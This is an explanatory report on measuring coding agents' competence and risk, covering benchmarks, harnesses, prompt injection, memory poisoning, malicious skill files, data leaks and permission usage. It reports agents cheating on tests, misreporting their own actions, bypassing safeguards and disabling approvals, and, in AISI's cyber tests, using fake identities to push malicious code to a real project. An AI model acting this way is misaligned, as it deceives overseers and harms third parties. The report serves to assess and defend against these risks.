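An agent that scores 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 on five tasks has a partial score of 62%, the average, and a binary score of 20%, because only the first task counts as a pass. The best binary score in Snorkel AI's list is 44.33%, for Opus 5 with a cap of 500 steps.

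The binary score suits unattended work better. If the agent in set-up C moves 80% of the shop's customer accounts to a new format and stops, the shop may be worse off in the morning than if the agent had never started. In set-up B the developer is at her desk and can finish the job, so the partial score helps her estimate how much work she'll save.

Two OSWorld 2.0 figures may not be comparable even when both use binary scoring. *RSIAgent* uses only the 82 tasks that run offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 but gives its agent a shell, while the main official baselines typically work only through the mouse and keyboard. In its runs, a language model also plays the user whenever a task requires information or authorisation from the user. Its result therefore doesn't measure how the agent would behave if a real developer refused or was unavailable.

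#### Cloud systems and networks

For cloud work, Artificial Analysis runs a version of IBM's ITBench on incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The agent reads alerts, event records and a map of the system, then names the components that caused the failure. It works from saved snapshots, so it diagnoses the fault without repairing anything. This is a fair test for an agent with read-only access. But the agent in set-up C could act on a wrong diagnosis and delete a healthy database, and the benchmark would score that diagnosis the same as any other wrong answer.

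The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses a simulated company network to test whether agents can carry out a 32-step attack. With this many steps, small differences in reliability at each step greatly change how often an agent completes the attack. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each step and no retries would complete all 32 in 19% of attempts, and with a 99% chance it would do so in 72%. Real agents can retry, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but a modest gain in general competence could still produce a large gain in completed attacks. Partial progress is the more cautious measure here, because an intruder who gets through half the steps may already have broken into several machines.

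### Autonomy and memory

The usual measure of how much an agent can do alone is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, METR rates the difficulty of each task by how long people took to do it. It then has the agent try the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified notation, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

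P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*, and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *t* = *h* / 4^(1/*k*).

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if *k* is 1. If *k* is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only 45 minutes. The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon because success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent that fails half of its 12-hour tasks also fails a fair number of much shorter ones. Even 80% is a low standard for set-up C. If every nightly job had an 80% chance of success and the results were independent, the shop would have about one week in five without a failure.

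Because the hours are human hours, a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can leave the agent alone for 12 hours.

#### Why one model has two very different horizons

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in its standard harness.

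The 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. The second figure is so large because the model then passes most of the longest tasks, and the curve has hardly dropped by the end of the suite. The curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task the model attempted, so a few results either way can move that point a great deal.

The lower figure is better for a profile, though it may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The profile should also report the cheating, since a developer who reads "all tests pass" would want to know that the model sometimes tries to pass the tests without doing the task. METR cautions that the prompts in an evaluation can influence how often a model cheats, so that rate may not carry over to another harness.

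*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest results from a suite that now includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR's original plot had shown the time horizon doubling every four months. The models did much worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

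Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, thinks the horizons mislead for a related reason. Tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong are tidier than real work, so a benchmark made of them will overstate the agent's ability. Naam credits METR with recognising this problem. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. One company's internal tasks are not a controlled test either, but they are closer than a benchmark to most of a shop's work.

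METR also depends on the developers for access. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks, one of which was a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it, and OpenAI had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Tests of memory across sessions

Benchmarks cover persistent memory much less thoroughly, and some that sound relevant measure something else. AA-LCR, from Artificial Analysis, tests reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), but the model reads them all in one session and keeps nothing for later sessions.

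Continual Learning Bench, in Snorkel AI's list, comes closer because it measures whether an agent improves over a series of related tasks in which earlier events affect later ones. Sonnet 4.6 has the highest score at +0.196, followed by GPT-5.4 at +0.189. These are gains in a reward score, not percentages of tasks solved, and both models are older than the current leaders. SlopCode Bench, in the same list, changes a program's requirements as the work goes on, so the agent has to build on its own earlier code. The repository may be the only "memory" involved. The best score is 28.06%.

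Neither benchmark tests the risks of the memory designs in products such as Codex and Hermes. A direct test would give one agent the same series of jobs with its notes switched on and then off. It would also plant an outdated fact or a hostile instruction in an early session to see whether it affected a later one. Without such results, a profile's memory entry can include who writes the notes and when the agent reads them, but there is little evidence on whether the notes make the agent's work better or worse.

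### A score belongs to a model and a harness

People tend to speak of "the score of GPT-5.5", but the tester always runs a model inside some harness, and the choice of harness can change the result considerably:

| Model | Benchmark | Score in one harness | Score in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.4% in Codex | 78.2% in Terminus 2 |
| Muse Wonder Full | ShellBench | 56% in Pi | 38.1% in Claude Code |
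| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% in Provider Adapter | 62.7% in Standard |

The first row comes from the official Terminal-Bench table, where Terminus 2 is the Terminal-Bench team's own harness. ShellBench, which appeared in November 2026, tests everyday errands with email, calendars and bills. UA.News' *Agenci AI nie wykonali ponad jednej trzeciej prób codziennych zadań* relays TechCrunch's account of it in Polish. The choice of model generally mattered more than the harness, but the harness made a bigger difference for more advanced models. It could even reverse a ranking, as when GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code.

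The last row is an extreme case from outside coding. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's near-perfect result came from a specialised harness that rival developers can't use.

A shop that uses Pi therefore doesn't learn much from a score measured in Claude Code. The published score is also likely to overstate the agent's ability. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, a page from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that its leaderboard lists only the best harness for each model. It adds that some harnesses change the model's reasoning effort in ways that an outside tester can't see or correct. In Snorkel AI's table, most models run at maximum effort, and the shop may well choose a cheaper setting.

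Permissions also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench, nobody has to approve the agent's commands. With the same model, an unattended run of Claude Code in Manual mode would presumably score far lower. A useful competence entry might read "Terminal-Bench 4.0: 64.8%, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code at maximum effort, October 2026; the shop uses medium effort." This lets a reader see what the number applies to, though it is longer than "65% on Terminal-Bench".

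Average scores also don't show how consistent an agent is. The ShellBench researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions, and even the best model succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. One success is therefore only weak evidence that an agent will succeed at the same task again.

### Competence and risk

A coding agent that scores higher on a benchmark can be safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes one such model. GPT-6.1 Terra solves 50.3% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 21.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI says the new model is more likely to stay within the scope of its task and to be honest about what it couldn't do, and that it held up well against prompt injection. These traits should make accidents rarer. But the model also meets OpenAI's highest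 threshold for cybersecurity risk, so someone who managed to misuse it could do more damage. The evidence on both sides comes from OpenAI's own tests.

Suppose the shop switches set-up C from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra. When the agent removes duplicate orders from the live database, the new model is less likely to mistake two real orders from the same customer for duplicates and delete one. When the agent reads a complaint containing a prompt injection aimed at the order database, the new model is less likely to follow the injection. But if it does, it is more likely to succeed and better able to get past any other safeguards. Whether the shop is safer overall depends on how often each situation occurs, which no benchmark measures.

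If the shop's profile recorded only access, it would be identical before and after the switch, because the agent has production credentials and needs no approval in both cases. A profile of competence alone would show 50.3% for set-up A as well, and a weak model in set-up C would look safest of all. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash solves 11.2% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a scheme that treated low capability as low risk would approve it even with access to every customer's order.

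A failure rate also does not convert directly into an accident rate. Terminal-Bench reports that in most of the remaining errors in version 4.0, the model refused the task or ran past its output limit, and neither does any damage. An attempt can also do damage and still count as a success if the verifier checks only the result. ShellBench scores safety separately, and 15.7% of all attempts broke at least one safety requirement, including some that otherwise produced the right answer. In one task involving laptop handover notes, agents failed to spot and hide a confidential banking token in 18.6% of attempts.

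An agent's competence can also increase its access. Treating the two as independent is reasonable when an agent uses only what someone has given it. In METR's tests, however, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained source code that the testers had hidden from it. A skilled enough agent in set-up B might likewise find a forgotten cloud key in an old configuration file, or a flaw in the sandbox. Someone therefore has to search the repository and its history for keys before the shop enters "Cloud credentials: none".

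## Experiments on insecure code, misdirection and overreach

Benchmarks usually measure only whether an agent finished its task. Researchers run separate experiments to test whether the agent writes code with security holes, follows instructions from third parties, or does things nobody wanted. In these experiments, they control what the agent reads and what it can access.

Someone filling in a capability profile wants to know how much danger each capability adds. Measuring that requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without the capability. If the online shop ran set-up A on one model and set-up C on another, and C did more damage, the shop couldn't tell whether the cloud credentials or the model caused the difference. Most experiments compare models or whole products instead. Only two of those below changed an agent's tools or permissions while keeping the model the same,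 and one of them involved no programming.

### Insecure code

The best-known figure on insecure code predates coding agents. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2022) tested GitHub Copilot when it only completed code. Copilot filled in the missing part of programs in 89 scenarios where a careless programmer could easily introduce a well-known security flaw. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers chose scenarios where a flaw was likely, so this figure does not estimate how often Copilot's code was insecure in general.

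Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, studied the programmers instead. They gave 47 people security-related tasks and gave some of them an assistant built on an early OpenAI code model. The people with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Because only one group had the assistant, the experiment isolates the effect of its suggestions on a person. This is relevant to set-up A, where the developer's review is the main safeguard.

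Later studies give an agent a whole repository and test both whether its code works and whether it is secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 feature requests from open-source projects, all for features that human programmers had introduced a vulnerability with when they first added them. SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61% of the requests but working and secure code for only 10.5%, so about five in six of its working solutions were insecure. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not fix the problem.

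A test like SWE-bench would have given this agent the 61% without measuring the security of its code. But the study can't show that agents are worse than people at security, because it selected only tasks that the original programmers had got wrong, so they failed all 200.

*SecureAgentBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests combinations of three harnesses and three models on 105 tasks. The best combination, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3.1, produced correct and secure code for 15.2% of the tasks. Some agents also introduced vulnerabilities that the original projects never had. Explicit reminders about security made no significant difference.

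Since each model ran in all three harnesses, this design comes closer to isolating a capability. But the harnesses differ in tools, instructions and loops all at once, so the results can't show what any single feature contributes, such as permission to run the code before submitting it. The models in both studies are also well over a year old, so the shop shouldn't expect the same rates from a current one. For current models too, a competence entry based on functional tests probably leaves security out.

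### Risk source, failure mode and harm

An agent can write sound code and still do damage by following the wrong person's instructions. In *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) classify such failures by risk source (where the danger came from), failure mode (what the agent did wrong) and harm (the damage that followed).

Suppose the shop's agent opens a file in a project that a developer has just downloaded, follows an instruction in it to run a script, and leaks customers' orders. The risk source is the poisoned file in the repository, the failure mode is running an unsafe script, and the harm is a loss of privacy. A hostile customer complaint is a different risk source that could lead to the same failure and harm.

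The researchers adapted an existing taxonomy for agents in general and added four categories for Codex:

- **Repository artifact injection**, a risk source, is malicious text in the project's own files.
- **Dependency or MCP supply-chain compromise**, also a risk source, comes from outside code that the project uses or from a connected tool server.
- **Destructive workspace mutation**, a failure mode, covers harmful changes to the files the agent is working on.
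- **Unsafe shell or script execution**, also a failure mode, covers commands the agent should not have run.

The risk classification adds no new kinds of harm, because the existing ones already cover harm to privacy, finances, security and reputation, as well as lost function. However, it defines some existing categories more precisely. "Direct" prompt injection now includes hostile text that a user pastes into a request, such as the body of a bug report. "Indirect" prompt injection is hostile text the agent comes across while working, such as in outside documentation. Some sources of risk need no attacker, such as an out-of-date copy of the repository or a misleading error message.

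The taxonomy fits a capability profile well because many of the risk sources correspond to something the agent can read, and many of the failure modes to something it can do. The shop can prevent a hostile complaint from leading to a stolen database by either stopping the agent from reading complaints or taking away its database key.

The benchmark built on the taxonomy, ATBench-Codex, is less useful for this purpose. It tests whether other models can tell synthetic records of safe Codex sessions from those of unsafe ones. It doesn't measure how often Codex itself behaves unsafely.

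The results matter to anyone who uses a second model as a monitor. Llama Guard 4, a safety-filtering model, recognised only 34% of the unsafe sessions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, recognised 99%, but nearly half of the sessions it flagged were safe. The research group's own system did best, recognising 92% of the unsafe sessions and classifying 82% of all sessions correctly. Most of the models did worse on Codex sessions than on sessions from OpenClaw, an agent that works across messaging and other outside services. The gaps were largest in categories specific to repositories, including the four new ones. A monitor that performs well on general agent behaviour may therefore be weaker on code.

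### How often prompt injection works

Coding editors let developers write rule files that set the agent's style and behavior, and developers often download these files from one another. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot on 314 hostile instructions placed in such files. In the worst case, the editor ran the malicious command in 84% of attempts.

The rates were far lower in the 2026 comparison of Codex and Claude Code by Trajectory Labs. The attacks, products and models all differ from those tested a year earlier, so the lower rates don't show that the problem shrank by that much. The comparison is one of the two experiments that kept the model fixed, and it found that giving Codex full access roughly tripled the success rate of the attacks.

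*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that handle simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, where some of the text they read contains an attacker's instruction. One of the defences it tested on GPT-4o was a tool filter. Before reading anything untrusted, the model chose the tools that the user's task required, and the harness removed the rest. With the filter, the attacks' success rate fell from around half to 7.5%.

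Limiting an agent's tools can protect it even if its model is no better at spotting a trick. This fails when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. Coding agents are normally in this situation because they need the shell for their work, so a sandbox is likely to help more than a shorter list of tools.

None of these experiments repeated the attacks with the coding agent's shell or network access turned off, so they don't measure how much difference either restriction makes. Some of the effect can still be inferred. Each restriction blocks particular harms but leaves the agent just as easy to mislead. An agent without network access can't send the order database to a stranger, but it can still delete the database if it is on the same machine. Without a shell, an agent can't run a malicious script, but it can still add one to the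 code for someone else to run later.

### Poisoned memory

Text on a web page ordinarily affects an agent only in the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent stores the instruction, it can take effect much later. In set-up C this might happen as follows:

1. On Monday night, the agent reads a complaint which mentions that order reports should also go to a certain outside address. It has no report to write, so nothing happens, but it saves the address in its notes.
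2. On Tuesday, somebody at the shop recognises the complaint as a fraud and deletes it.
3. On Friday night, the developer asks for an order report. The harness loads the notes, and the agent sends a copy to the address.

Deleting the complaint did not affect the note. By Friday the instruction also looked like an earlier request from the shop, because the note did not include where the instruction came from. The attacker did not need to know when the agent would next handle order data.

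Attacks that poison an agent's memory have had high success rates in experiments. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on three agents, for driving, answering questions and managing health records, that look up similar past cases before they act. The researchers planted cases that the agent would retrieve when a request contained a trigger phrase. With less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average. Performance on ordinary requests fell by no more than 1%, so routine testing would be unlikely to reveal the poisoning.

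That attack requires direct write access to the memory. *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only ordinary user access to an agent whose memory is shared by all users. By asking carefully designed questions, the attacker got the agent to store harmful records more than 95% of the time. On average, more than 70% of the attacks then succeeded against later users.

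Both studies compare poisoned and clean memory in the same agent, so they show what bad contents can do, but not how much more dangerous an agent becomes when it gets a memory at all. That would require comparing an agent that has memory with the same agent reading the same hostile text and keeping nothing. Neither study used a coding agent, and the memory designs also differ. Codex has a model rewrite its notes, which might remove a planted instruction or make it sound more official. The closest thing to a shared memory at the shop is an instruction file in the repository, which every developer's agent reads.

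### Malicious skills

A malicious skill persists because it stays in a folder until somebody removes it. In August 2026, *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues) tested what two agents do with such files. Some of the researchers work at Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers can use both agents.

The researchers began with 471 attack commands from a public library that security teams use to test their own defences. Six language models each wrote a harmless description of every command, which gave 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required set-up step. The researchers then put one file in a repository and asked an agent to build a simple web app there. Neither agent needed approval for any action, and each run lasted at most two minutes.

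Across 5,629 completed runs, the attack counted as successful in 95.5–96.1% of Gemini CLI runs and 71.6–74.0% of Qwen Code runs. The higher figure in each range includes a correction for clear statements of intent that the automatic judges had missed. Results were similar whichever model had written the description.

These percentages measure how often the agents stated that they would run the command, not how often a break-in succeeded. The researchers confirmed that a command ran in only one of the 5,629 runs. They attribute this to a restrictive sandbox and to the time limit, which cut agents off before a command finished. But they also report that two minutes had been enough in trial runs for both agents to start or decline the command, which is hard to reconcile with the time-limit explanation. The study is therefore good evidence that the agents were willing to obey, but poor evidence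 of what would have happened next.

The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than the narrow range suggests. Three small language models judged the transcripts, and their individual verdicts would have put its rate at 22%, 72% and 95%. Qwen Code often mentioned the set-up step and then moved on without clearly committing to it. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the judges' votes, which led to an estimate of 70.9%, close to the rate from the judges' majority vote.

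The agents recognised the danger and refused in only 112 runs (2%). In most of the other failed attacks, the agent never mentioned the set-up step or mentioned it without acting on it. Qwen Code declined the step 74 times because it saw the step as unrelated to building a web app, not because it recognised the danger. An attacker could get around this by making the step look relevant.

Yang and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to these files depends on the agent, not on who wrote the file. But the two agents differ in both model and harness. Qwen Code began as an adaptation of Gemini CLI, so the models may account for most of the gap, but nobody ran either model in the other harness. The researchers also recommend that a person approve risky actions such as shell commands, but they didn't test this safeguard. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers missed most of the dangerous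 commands, so approval may not be enough.

The study's results suggest that an agent without network access is still exposed to many attacks. Attacks that steal data or communicate with the attacker's own computers depend most obviously on a connection, and they made up only 359 of the 5,629 runs, about 6%. Many of the others, such as switching off a security log, would work without one. However, this mix reflects the study's library of commands, not what real attackers do. The two agents differed most on attacks that depend on the network. Gemini CLI agreed to 95.5% of the data-theft commands and Qwen Code to 38.5%.

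Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that checked 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 627.

### Leaks in routine work

Agents also expose data when nobody is trying to make them. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea jointly tested this on 12 ordinary office and technical tasks. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (June 2026), Baek, Noh and colleagues describe three agents built on two closed models and one open model that they don't name.

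In one task, typical of a coding agent's work, the agent had to move the configuration for building and releasing software from a private repository to a public template, leaving out the deployment tokens, server addresses and secret keys in the files. Two of the models met every criterion for doing the task correctly, and the third met 81%. But no model met every criterion for handling the data safely in more than 10% of its runs. In another task, the agent had to look up security vulnerabilities, file issues about them and write a report. The models met 97–100% of the correctness criteria, but only 10% of runs were fully safe.

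These all-or-nothing figures are strict, since each task had 5 to 15 criteria and a run failed if the agent missed any of them. When the criteria are counted individually, the agents met at least 80% of the safety criteria overall. The strict count seems more appropriate for secrets, because one published key may be enough to let an intruder in.

Each institute built its own test system and ran each task ten times per model. The results below are for the six tasks that Singapore designed, with 60 runs in each row:

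| Model | Test system | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 38.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
| A | Korea | 41.7% | 56.7% | 15.0% |
| B | Singapore | 58.3% | 100% | 58.3% |
| B | Korea | 35.0% | 98.3% | 35.0% |
| C | Singapore | 50.0% | 55.0% | 23.3% |
| C | Korea | 43.3% | 47.5% | 26.7% |

Model B was fully correct far less often in Korea's system than in Singapore's, but almost exactly as safe. The model was the same in both, but the systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate a capability. For instance, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question in Korea's system, while the agent and the user took turns in Singapore's. The result does support the decision to score correctness and safety separately, since only correctness changed much.

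An agent can also seem safe because it fails early. For example, an agent that never sends an email can't include a password in one. Baek and colleagues excluded such cases from the safety score and reported how common they were. The highest rate was 19%, for model C on the Korean tasks in Korea's system.

The agents' own accounts of their work were unreliable. In a refund task, one agent correctly noted that the customer's risk flags were confidential, then listed them in a message to the customer, and afterwards recorded that it had not revealed them. To catch a leak like this, a developer using set-up C would have to check the tool calls and not only read the morning summary.

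The researchers deliberately gave the agents access to everything in the test environment. They did not repeat the tasks with the irrelevant secrets removed, so the results don't show how much narrower access would have helped. In the migration task, it seems obvious that removing the key from the file would have prevented the agent from copying it.

### Unsanctioned actions in cyber tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally found a more serious kind of overreach while testing seven models on a challenge in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off and internet access deliberately left open so that agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 separate actions against real people and organisations.

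Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. By subtraction, Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. The test had no live monitoring, so the institute's security team noticed the episode only because of unusual network traffic.

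AISI gives several reasons for the agents' behavior. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything needed to solve the challenge as intended.

Every run had internet access, so there is no comparison group to show how much that access contributed. AISI had opened the connection for downloads, but it also let an agent open accounts and write to strangers, which shows that "network access: yes" is too coarse an entry for a profile. A profile should list read access and posting access separately, and name the sites involved.

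It also shows that agents can pass information between sessions without a memory feature. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The entry "Notes between sessions: none" would be correct for these agents but misleading. An agent in set-up B could similarly leave a comment in the shop's code, which the next session may read.

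#### The supply-chain simulation

AISI followed this up in a simulation where nothing the agent did could reach a real system. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how a second model, usually Claude Opus 5, invents the result of each tool call. If the agent notices a mistake in the simulation, the second model can go back and try again. The agent can also start from a compaction summary, as though it had already been working for hours, which saves running the whole session. Such summaries had played a part in the July incident.

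The test measures how often models carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software the victims depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The filters against cyber misuse were off again. According to the same article, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target when the test was repeated with clearer instructions stating that only the listed local systems were in scope.

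The experiment changed the model and kept the simulated situation the same, whereas a capability profile needs the reverse. The differences in results therefore come from the models, and they are large enough that a profile should name the model as well as its access. The repeat changed only the wording of the instructions, and its result is a reason not to count a written limit as a barrier.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while the two older models never did. An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. "Asks before risky actions" is therefore a weak safeguard in an unattended set-up unless the harness denies permission whenever nobody is there to answer.

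The main limit on these results is that a model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation. The results also come from a model working on a cyberattack task without its usual filters. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) shows that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was already in testing by December.

OpenAI's own alignment evaluations ranked the models in the opposite order, with Astra breaking the rules set for it less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra had 34 serious flags, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73.

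Both findings can be true, because a model may overstep less often in everyday work and more often when it faces a very hard attack task with its filters off. The everyday figure is closer to the shop's situation, but the few flagged cases are the kind the shop should worry about. In one, Astra changed a deployment script to get past a safeguard on a live system. In another, it scheduled an automation after enabling every action and turning off approval for all of them. An agent that can edit its own permission settings may not stay in the mode its profile records, so the profile should include who can change them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

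AISI's later study of the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), ran more models through simulated cyber challenges. Most of them sometimes took unsanctioned actions, and Mythos 5 did so most often. When a model stopped short of attacking an outside target, the reason it wrote down was either that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, or that some practical obstacle stood in the way. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but a model that stops only because of an obstacle might go ahead if given more access. Rerunning the same models without the obstacles would show how many do.

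## How developers use and configure coding agents

In those experiments, researchers decided what each agent could access and who had to approve its actions, but in ordinary work developers decide this themselves, often in the middle of a job. Some evidence of what they allow comes from vendors' usage records and from the configuration files and pull requests that many projects publish on GitHub.

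### How long agents work and how much people check

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, through which other companies build agents on Claude. The company can follow an interactive Claude Code session from start to finish. From the API, it drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which it could not link into sessions. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

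The median turn in Claude Code, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops for any reason, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as new users arrived. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic concludes that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. These figures cover only interactive sessions, so they presumably leave out unattended runs like those in set-up C.

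At the time of Anthropic's analysis, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that, with experience, people stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead.

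The reasons for the interruptions only partly support that. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed. Watching also works better for a long series of edits than for a single command that deletes a database, because the data may be gone before the developer reacts.

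On the API, people supervised agents less on more complex tasks. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement.

An agent's access can also grow during a session. In 12% of the cases where Claude stopped work on its own, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access. A developer who responds by pasting in a key changes the agent's capability profile, probably without telling whoever maintains that profile.

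#### Approvals and allow rules

According to Anthropic's August 2026 case for making auto mode the default, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The company suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another design. Approval logs also don't show whether users read the request. The study with paid testers is more informative on this point because it measured what people did when the command was dangerous.

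As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. The company also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. It doesn't say whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. Either way, a profile entry that reads "asks before shell commands" would be wrong for many people who use the product in manual mode.

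Anthropic also compared harm under the two modes in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded each session for severity and for whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and they may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce the same gap. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they are not accident rates for ordinary use.

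#### Risky and irreversible actions

For the API sample, Claude scored each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, among the riskier examples in the study. Hiding code that steals keys averaged 6.0, though many of those cases were probably security tests. The scores are useful for comparing actions but don't correspond to probabilities of harm.

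By the same classification, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 0.8% is a rate per call, so the chance of an irreversible call is higher over a whole job, though Anthropic calls its headline numbers reassuring. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job of 100 calls would include at least one about 55% of the time. In reality, only agents with the necessary access can make them, so the average is likely too high for set-up B, which can reach only the developer's own copy of the code, and too low for set-up C. The figure also isn't specific to coding agents, because just under half of the sampled calls were for software engineering.

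### Configuration files in public repositories

Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 32,564 established open-source repositories for files that configure Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini or Codex. They found such files in 2,853 repositories as of February 2026. An earlier count of 2,926 included repositories whose only configuration files were empty, came with bundled third-party code or fitted none of the study's categories.

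Of the 2,853 repositories, 90.6% had instruction files, often as their only configuration. Only 158 defined skills and 131 defined sub-agents. Of the 601 skills, 47 (about 8%) came with a folder of scripts. The others can still affect what an agent runs, because an agent with a shell can follow plain-text instructions about which commands to use.

*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) is larger, covering 4,738 repositories with data collected from March. It includes instruction files from 4,463 of them, but MCP configurations from only 124 and hooks from only 101. Hooks are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points, for example to check a command before it executes. This suggests that developers of public projects mostly guide their agents with written instructions and seldom commit anything that enforces a limit.

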